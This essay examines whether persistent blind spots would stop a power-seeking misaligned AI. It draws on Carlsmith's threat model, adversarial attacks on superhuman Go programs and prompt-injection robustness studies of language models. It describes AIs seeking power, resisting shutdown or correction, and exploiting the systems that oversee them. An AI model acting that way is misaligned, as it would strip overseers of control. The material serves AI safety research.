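# Whether persistent blind spots would hinder a power-seeking misaligned AI

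## The claim, the replies and the terms they use

A blind spot is a systematic failure that recurs whenever a specific kind of situation arises. An AI system can have blind spots even at a task it does far better than people. Go programs that outclass every human player, for instance, lose to one odd strategy. A number of researchers worry that a very capable AI system with the wrong goals might try to take power from people. Some people are hopeful because they think that, if even very strong systems keep such blind spots, one of them would sooner or later hinder an AI that tried to take power. Others think these people underestimate what an agent in the open world can do about its weaknesses, or overestimate how much those weaknesses matter.

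### An AI that seeks power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, picks out the worrying kind of system by three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, business or military strategy, and persuasion.
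- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, roughly as well as a person, how things would go if it tried to keep its operators from switching it off.

A system can have one of these properties without the other. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, as a planner. But AlphaGo has no strategic awareness on this definition, because its model covers only the Go board. This limit matters for evidence from Go programs, since they cannot represent the option of not playing.

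The definition also sets a low bar for capability. The system has to beat the best humans at *some* set of tasks, but it can be hopeless at others. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that one can always arrange circumstances in which a system makes a mistake or falls for a deception.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI that is merely bad at its job is not misaligned. In Carlsmith's example, a system trying to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price, but its goal is fine. Misaligned behaviour is "unintended but still competent", more like a heat-seeking missile following the wrong target than a nuclear plant melting down.

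Misalignment does not have to involve power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid which, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the AI is not trying to get more computers or resisting the engineers who come to fix it. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from correction because they help with many goals. The reason to expect it is that an agent will get more of almost anything it wants if it stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged and controls more resources, and an agent with strategic awareness can work this out. Carlsmith points to a crude version in an OpenAI experiment, where AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps although nobody rewarded them for touching either.

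The likelihood of all this is very uncertain. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070, and a year later raised the estimate to above 10%.

### Good on average, bad at worst

Average-case competence is how well something does in the situations it ordinarily meets. Worst-case robustness is how well it does in the situations that are worst for it, including those an opponent has chosen. A bicycle lock that holds against every passer-by who tugs on it, but springs open for anyone who pushes the barrel of a pen into the keyhole, has excellent average-case competence and terrible worst-case robustness.

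The thief who opens a bicycle lock with a pen has created a hostile situation, one that an opponent arranges to make the system fail. The trick was easy to find because the lock is a frozen target, which means it does not change while an opponent studies and tests it. The thief could buy one and experiment at home for a month. Using three locks of the same model would not help much, because the pen opens all of them. This is a shared failure, one that affects every attempt or every copy alike.

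For AI systems, worst-case robustness can lag far behind average-case competence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, gives figures for image classifiers. At the time, the best classifier correctly labelled 91.0% of the ordinary images in ImageNet, a standard test set. A leading defence called DensePure could guarantee a correct label for 77.8% of images if an opponent could change the pixels very slightly, and for only 54.6% if the opponent could change them somewhat more, though still too little for a person to see. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, correctly labelled 62% of unaltered images. DensePure may do better against real attacks than it can guarantee, and the figures are more than three years old, but they still illustrate the lag. FAR AI thought it quite possible that the lag would continue.

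### Random errors and incoherent goals

Blind spots differ from ordinary unreliability, though people often confuse the two. Suppose two AI agents each fail one task in ten. The careless agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task, while the blind agent always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at the tenth. If each gets three tries at every task and the careless agent's failures are independent of one another, it fails all three tries only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The blind agent still fails one task in ten, however many tries it gets.

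Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates hide the difference between a careless agent, which sometimes fails at any task, and a blind agent, which always fails at some tasks and always succeeds at the rest. One of their measures reveals it. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The careless agent, with *p* = 0.9 on every task, scores 0.64. The blind agent, with a *p* of either 1 or 0, scores a perfect 1. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence against blind spots, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They left out adversarial attacks, and their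 robustness tests cover changes such as a database returning its fields in a new order or a customer phrasing a request differently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same distinction into a formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour varies around that average. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and error is squared, the careless agent has a bias of 0.1 on each task. Its bias² is therefore 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so variance makes up nine tenths of its error, while the blind agent has no variance.

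Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance shrank in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging repeated attempts can therefore reduce random error but not the consistent error that a blind spot produces. Outside the laboratory, even random error can be hard to reduce this way, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot undo the action and average several attempts.

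A system with incoherent goals, by contrast, pursues nothing steadily, and does one thing today and something at odds with it tomorrow. Hägele and colleagues care most about this possibility. They found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, and they predict that future failures will often look like industrial accidents and less often like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. If they are right, that is a reason to doubt that an AI would keep up a long campaign for power, but it would not show that a blind spot would stop an AI that did.

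Hägele and colleagues read bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, but a blind spot also shows up as bias, even without a wrong goal, so the arithmetic can't distinguish the two. For example, the Go program that loses to the odd strategy plays to win throughout. Their models also date from 2025. Their main measurements use tasks with known answers and no opponent, so they might miss a weakness that only an opponent would expose.

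### The claim in steps

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) contains an early statement of the idea behind the hopeful conclusion. Its "Achilles Heel hypothesis" is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI) can be very successful at reaching its goals and still have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. An Achilles heel in Casper's sense is a weakness that designers or training can introduce, that stays in the system over time, and that causes failures in niche situations but does little or no harm to typical performance.

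One of Casper's examples involves two envelopes. Each contains at least $8, and one contains twice as much as the other. The agent picks an envelope, which holds some amount X, and someone offers to let it switch for a $1 fee. An agent with the wrong attitude to probability may reason that the other envelope is equally likely to hold 2X or half of X, which makes it worth 1.25X on average. Since X is at least $8, switching seems to gain the agent at least $2, so the $1 fee seems worth paying. After switching, the agent can reason the same way about switching back, and pay again. The situation is symmetrical, so the agent never had a reason to switch. An agent with this flaw could run a large company for years without trouble, as long as nobody offered it this kind of choice.

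Casper's argument is theoretical, and the weaknesses are high-level errors in reasoning about decisions, some of which designers might plant on purpose to keep a system contained. The claim about power-seeking needs something broader, namely weaknesses of any sort, including ones that nobody planted. In full it runs:

1. Very capable AI systems keep persistent blind spots. These are blind spots that survive further training, greater capability or attempts at repair, or that give way to similar ones.
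2. Gaining power takes a long series of actions, and along the way the system will run into its blind spots by chance, or opponents will find them and use them.
3. Running into them defeats the attempt.

So persistent blind spots would stop a misaligned AI that seeks power, or at least seriously hinder it.

The argument needs all three premises, and they require different kinds of evidence. Experiments on current systems bear most directly on premise 1. Premise 2 covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. How often an agent runs into a rare situation by chance depends on how rare the situation is and how long the agent pursues power. Whether opponents find the weakness depends on whether they can study the system at leisure.

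Premise 3 is a strong claim. In its standard for considering robustness solved, FAR AI was willing to tolerate attackers who could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more resources in a trade, or temporarily divert most of a system's resources without lasting damage. A misaligned AI could presumably tolerate the same losses without being defeated.

### The four replies

Critics of the claim can grant premise 1 and argue in one of four ways that an agent would cope with its blind spots.

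One reply is that an agent in the open world can avoid hostile situations. A Go program has to play any opponent, whereas an agent with strategic awareness can choose whom to deal with, or keep quiet enough to avoid being attacked. This is an objection to premise 2, mainly to the part about opponents, since avoiding enemies does little about a blind spot that turns up in ordinary work. The reply also assumes that the agent can recognise a hostile situation, which it might be bad at.

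The agent can also notice that it is failing. This is an objection to premise 3, because a failure caught early is often only a setback. But the agent has to notice in time to act, and some blind spots that make it fail at a task also keep it from noticing the failure. For example, the agent with the envelopes can pay its tenth dollar and still believe that it is ahead.

Once the agent has noticed a failure, it can switch tactics. This reply also targets premise 3, and it is stronger than the arithmetic about repeated tries may suggest. Repeating a tactic does not help against a systematic failure, but a different tactic may avoid the weak point. Recovery means noticing the failure in time and still reaching the goal, whether by correcting the error or by using another tactic. The main worry is shared failure, because switching does not help if the same misunderstanding affects every tactic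 the agent can think of, or every copy of the agent.

Finally, average-case competence may be enough. On this view, people and organisations gain power mostly by doing ordinary things well, and an AI could do the same without being robust against a clever enemy. This is an objection to premise 2, since it implies that an agent can gain power without entering the situations where it fails. It is also an objection to premise 3 if steady success elsewhere outweighs the occasional disaster. But seeking power makes enemies. Carlsmith describes power-seeking agents as being in an adversarial relationship with the humans who do not want them to succeed, and those humans have strong reason to look for the situations where the agent fails.

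Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Casper notes that a system that knows about a weakness may be able to fix it, or may build a successor without it. He concludes that most Achilles heels would not be stable by default in a system that creates successors.

### Exploited systems and dangerous systems

FAR AI discusses a closely related dispute in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, in a short passage headed "Incompetent adversarial examples". (An adversarial example is an input built to make a system fail.) The passage begins with the objection that adversarial examples may be an encouraging sign that current AI is far from being a threat. On this view, incompetence alone is unlikely to make an AI system a grave danger to humanity, so the systems to fear are capable ones that pursue misaligned goals. But most adversarial examples so far look like incompetence, with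 the system misunderstanding something basic about the world.

FAR AI partly agrees with the intuition. It accepts that the ubiquity of adversarial examples is some reason to expect transformative AI later, but adds that they have been known for over a decade, so people's estimates should mostly reflect them by now. It also does not expect an AI system to cause a catastrophe as a direct result of being exploited. Its main fear is that a powerful AI may exploit the helper systems developers use to train and check it, and end up misaligned as a result. Its secondary fear is that an aligned but exploitable AI could not hold bad actors in check, including misaligned AIs. In both cases, FAR AI sees the risk as coming from misaligned, highly capable systems, not from the systems they exploit.

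That seems right about where the harm would come from, but it treats the exploited systems and the dangerous ones as separate groups. FAR AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every machine-learning system of the time that solved a non-trivial task, and misaligned goals would not by themselves make a system an exception. So the dangerous AI and the AI systems guarding against it would plausibly both have blind spots. Premises 1 to 3 cover only the attacker's blind spots. To draw any reassurance from them, one also has to show that these would hinder the attacker more than its guards' blind spots would help it.

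## Experiments on superhuman Go programs

The best evidence for premise 1, that very capable systems have persistent blind spots, comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A player who loses a big group usually loses the game.

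KataGo, a program by David Wu, was the strongest public Go program when these experiments began in 2022. Its neural network, trained on tens of millions of games KataGo played against itself, proposes likely moves and estimates the chance of winning. To choose a move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and each position it examines is called a "visit". With one visit per move, which is effectively no search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Beyond about 128 visits per move, it is better than any human.

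Researchers already knew how to train an opponent that exploits a game-playing AI. But when Gleave and colleagues did this in 2020, they used simulated robots that performed worse than people, so the robots may have been exploitable just because they weren't very good. KataGo is superhuman at Go, so a general lack of skill can't explain why it is exploitable.

### Training an opponent for one program

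In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a much smaller network (the adversary) to beat a copy of KataGo (the victim) that stayed fixed during training. The adversary started from random settings, so it couldn't play Go at first. It played the victim repeatedly and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

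When KataGo trains against itself, its search can assume that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does. That assumption would be badly wrong for the adversary, which plays nothing like its victim. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it runs the victim's network on that position and takes a reply from the output. The adversary can do this because it is allowed to query the network on any position, though it has no access to the network's inner workings.

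The adversary's model of the victim is imperfect because it leaves out the victim's search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that imitates it, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search. The version without search was good enough for the main results.

An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so this one started against an earlier, weaker KataGo network that played without search. This was possible because KataGo's whole training history is public. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network.

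The first adversary trained this way played against six networks in turn, none of which used search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to lure KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the rules being used. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The trick stopped working once KataGo used even a little search.

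Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The rule also forced KataGo to play a bad move in some standoffs where passing is best. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program in 28 stages, which produced a different and much more serious attack. After the adversary reached the strongest network, they increased the victim's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move, and the adversary now had to win 75% of its games before each step.

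### The cyclic attack

The second attack goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates. By normal standards the group is dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a loop.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the loop from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the loop's last liberties and captures the whole thing.

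In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began its small group on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. For more than a hundred moves after that, KataGo could have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the moves it needed.

Extra search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches, against KataGo without the passing rule:

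| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Search helped KataGo more against an earlier, weaker adversary. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo had lost its last chance to win, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the final adversary had trained against deeper search, and its traps took about eight moves to close instead of six. In five positions from games this adversary had won, KataGo chose a losing move even with a billion visits.

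The attack took a fairly large amount of computing power. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), or 14.0% of the amount used to train KataGo. An earlier snapshot of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo, which beats every human, yet most amateurs can beat the adversary. A Go novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it had a novice's ranking.

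### Other programs, and a person

The adversary also played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had not played either program before, and its search still predicted the replies that KataGo would have made. It nevertheless won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but one would expect a novice-level player to win no games against such programs. A member of the team, commenting on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), reported that the adversary won these games with the same cyclic attack.

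People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur player, studied records of the adversary's games and then repeated the attack without computer help during play. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since beaten several more programs with the same attack.

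This matters for premise 2, which says that a system will run into its blind spots by chance or that opponents will find them. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a sparring partner. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the loops in the three years after its release. Turning the weakness into a reliable attack took a computer search that played about a million games against a copy of KataGo. After that, one person could learn the attack from game records and use it on programs that the adversary had rarely beaten. Programs built by different teams shared the weakness.

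At around the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. They used a similar method, including a search that consults AlphaZero's own network. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits. This is weaker evidence about superhuman play, because nobody has tested that copy against people. Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength is somewhere between that of the top 300 human players and slightly above the best.

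### KataGo did not notice

KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every turn, which could have warned it that it was in trouble. In the games it lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In one of Pelrine's games, the bot could no longer save its loop of stones by move 189, but it didn't resign until move 237, after it had lost them.

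The passing trick produced the same false confidence. After its last move, KataGo without search estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of those games.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances gave no warning because it came from the same network that misjudged the loop. Search could correct the estimate only if it looked far enough ahead to reach the capture, and the final adversary had learned to keep the capture beyond that depth. This weakens the reply that an agent can notice it is failing, since one error spoiled both KataGo's play and its judgement of how the game was going. But KataGo had no second source of information, because a loop in Go does no damage until the moment of capture. A company that misjudges its market can at least see its bank balance fall.

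### Why loops fool the network

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu said he thinks the problem comes from KataGo's convolutional network. In each layer, a point on the board exchanged information only with adjacent points, so information from further away had to pass from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of layers, as in a game of telephone.

Wu suspects that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass a total of four to the west. This gives the right answer for any group that branches like a tree, because a total never returns to where it started. In a loop, the total does return, and the network adds the same liberties again. A loop with four liberties left could then count as having eight or twelve and look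 safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which points it had already counted. That takes more of its capacity, and ordinary games almost never required it. Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe for another reason appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, one becomes important only every few years, and it tends to make the Go news. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single empty point, are extremely common, but a few layers are enough to cover the whole ring.

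Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. There is decent evidence for the part about loops. When he edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up, the misjudgement went away, even though the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke a loop by changing a single stone. This barely affected the real state of the game, but it caused a large change in a few parts of one late layer of the network. Later training on loops changed the same parts. However, the evidence does not show that the network passes totals around, and nobody seems to have traced the calculation.

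The explanation is that the network only passes information between neighbours and has seen too few examples of loops. Researchers have since tried both a different kind of network and more examples. A different network should not be vulnerable to loops if passing information between neighbours is essential to the problem, and more examples should fix it if the shortage is the whole cause.

### Three attempts at repair

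In December 2022, Wu began starting some of the games KataGo played against itself in its official training run from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. These were 0.08% of the games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary was winning almost no games, and it won none of 400 against a version of KataGo that used a moderate amount of search.

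Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo for another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured loops, but in the sample game they were in the middle of one side instead of the corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a team with several of the same members, tested three defences more thoroughly:

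- The first was more of Wu's repair. They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on cyclic positions for about 12 and 17 months.
- For the second, they staged an arms race. KataGo trained until it beat the latest adversary, a new adversary trained until it beat KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary.
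- For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. They trained it from scratch on games against itself. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

All three defended programs lost to freshly trained adversaries. The longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), gives these win rates, along with the computing power behind each adversary as a share of the victim's:

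| Defended program | Victim's visits | Kind of attack | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | cyclic | 81% | 5% |
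| After nine rounds | 4,096 | cyclic | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | cyclic | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network did worse than the December 2023 one despite its extra training, but the two played different adversaries, so this doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker. The 467% figure for the transformer is so high because the transformer was trained only briefly, while the adversary's total includes all the compute used for the original attack on KataGo. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

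Almost all the successful attacks were cyclic. They differed in the size and location of the loop and in the shape of the stones inside it, but a person could easily handle every variant. The version of KataGo trained in the arms race learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but then lost to the next variation. It had apparently learned to defend against particular loops without learning why loops are dangerous.

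The exception was the "gift" attack. KataGo gives away two stones in an exchange that only makes sense if it can capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The blunder is hard to explain, since KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The attack works less well than the cyclic ones when KataGo searches deeply, but it shows that KataGo has blind spots besides loops, and that an attacker can find a new one after the defenders have spent a year working on the old one.

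Go programs therefore meet both parts of the definition of a persistent blind spot. Attempts to fix their weakness involving loops of stones did not remove it, and a different weakness also appeared.

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutions were essential. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only itself never faces an opponent that would exploit the error. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the study, withdrew an earlier guess that convolutions were the cause and suggested that the newer attacks may place the collapse too many moves ahead for the network to predict. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would handle loops correctly.

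### Signs that repair is possible

The defences helped somewhat. Attacking the defended programs usually took more computing power per percentage point of win rate, and deeper search protected them better than it had protected the original. One new adversary beat the version of KataGo from the arms race in 81% of games at 512 visits but won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one attack also took little computing power. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. They also suggest training a program against a population of different opponents.

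However, the extra robustness KataGo gained in the arms race seems to have reduced its ordinary skill somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the original, undefended version won 66% of games against the one that had been through nine rounds.

Tseng and colleagues combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). They report that the hybrid resists cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but that some of these positions still fool it. KataGo added support for transformer networks in 2026. As of October 2026, no published Go program seems to have withstood a determined attempt to train a new adversary against it, and there seems to be no published attack on KataGo's transformers.

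### How Go differs from the open world

A program that loses at Go is in a much tighter spot than an agent that is trying to gain power. The experiments fix several things that the world leaves open:

- KataGo can't leave the game. It can resign, but that counts as a loss. An agent in the world can often abandon a deal or a plan that looks suspicious, and try something else next month.
- It can't choose its opponent. The experimenters sat it down, thousands of times, in front of the one player in the world that had trained to beat it.
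- It can't learn between games. The adversary played about a million games while its victim stayed frozen, and the victim walked into the same trap in the last game as in the first. Wu's repairs came from outside, over months. (Whether a real AI would be such a frozen target is a separate argument.) Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test any.
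- It can't win by other means. Only stones on the board count, so KataGo can't bribe the adversary, ask a human for advice or arrange for someone to unplug the other computer. It also can't make up for a lost group with gains outside the game.

These differences all make KataGo easier to defeat than an agent in the world would be, but others make it harder to defeat. The rules of Go are short and clear, and KataGo can simulate their consequences perfectly. Its opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone trying to defeat an AI in the world can lie to it, tamper with its data or cut off its electricity. KataGo is also further above human level at Go than AI systems are at most things. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, although they accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

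KataGo had also spent its entire training playing against an opponent, but that opponent was always KataGo itself. If Tseng and colleagues are right about self-play, this prepared it for an attack much less well than it might seem, because its opponent had the same blind spots.

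## Experiments on whether language models outgrow their blind spots

KataGo can only play Go, and an AI that could seek power would have to be much more general. Large language models are the closest things to general-purpose systems today. They are trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, and they can write programs, answer questions and operate a web browser. If language models lost their blind spots as they got bigger or did more reasoning before answering, premise 1 would be false for the systems that matter most.

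### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study led from FAR AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether size alone makes a model robust. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and Qwen2.5 models, which are newer and stronger, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were simple sorting tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email or positive film reviews from negative ones. Automated attacks added a short string of text to examples that a model had sorted correctly, and the team counted how often the model then got them wrong.

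Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge which of two words was longer, size made no difference. None of this showed up in the models' accuracy on unaltered text. The smallest Pythia model sorted at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, and the largest at least 99%.

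Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. In each round, researchers attack the model, then train it on the altered examples labeled with the correct answers. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach that level, but more computing power.

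The protection was narrower than these figures suggest. When the added string appeared slightly earlier in the text than it had in training, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it appeared at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected. Similarly, KataGo learned to handle particular loops and then lost to new ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, so its size is a poor guide to how much protection training on it gives.

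Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for adversarial training. For every size of model, when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for an attack grew with the square root of the amount used for defence, a defender who used a hundred times as much would make the attacker use only ten times as much.

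The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might come out ahead with large enough models. They are extrapolating from fairly small models doing simple tasks, and they tested only one kind of defence. Even if they are right, an attacker with enough money could still attack a large model, though the attack would cost more than the defence did.

### Longer thinking

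Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps against attacks. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks.

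In one set of tests, a model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. The attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer, if the attacker's effort stayed fixed. The same happened in most settings when a model looked up an answer on a web page that contained planted instructions. An attacker with access to the model's inner workings still succeeded fairly often at the longest thinking times tested.

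Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five thinking-time settings it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts on average to succeed at the shortest setting, around 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6, about twice as many as at the shortest, at the longest.

More thinking did not help against an automated attacker that reworded forbidden requests until the model gave a useful answer. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Once the attacker had removed the obvious bad intent from a request, it was often unclear whether answering broke any rule, and more thinking could not resolve that ambiguity.

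More thinking helps on average, but unusually long thinking can be a sign that something has gone wrong. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often when the model had thought for unusually long than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found that longer reasoning also makes smaller, openly available models more robust, but makes them less robust if attackers can access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, and that models that are already robust gain the most. If that is right, longer reasoning will help least with very unfamiliar inputs, where blind spots seem most likely. KataGo fits this pattern,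 since extra search helped surprisingly little against loops it had rarely met in training.

### Planted instructions

An agent that reads email or browses the web may come across text that someone planted to give it orders. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers now regularly measure how vulnerable their models are to it, so it is one of the few weaknesses that researchers can track from model to model.

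*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

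More capable models were not clearly more robust. The correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and how often attacks on it succeeded was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Robustness seemed to depend more on who had trained the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

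The models also shared some of their failures. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and tried them on the others. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. An AI that relied on copies of other companies' models as a backup would therefore get less protection than if the models' failures were unrelated.

Comparing successive models from one developer on the same test shows the trend more clearly. The table shows four Claude models from 2026. The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a test that covers coding, using software tools and operating a computer screen. These figures are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The other columns give attackers' success rates against agents using a web browser without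 any extra safeguards around the model, which Anthropic published in the system card for Opus 5 (its report on the model's abilities and risks).

| Model | General test, within 15 attempts | Browser, with thinking | Browser, without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 4.30% |

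Opus 5 is much more robust than Opus 4.8 in every column. But Sonnet 5 is the most robust of the four models in a browser and the least robust on the general test, so a model can be good at resisting planted instructions in one setting and mediocre in another. Thinking made Opus 4.8 considerably easier to misdirect in the browser, whereas the OpenAI experiments would suggest the opposite.

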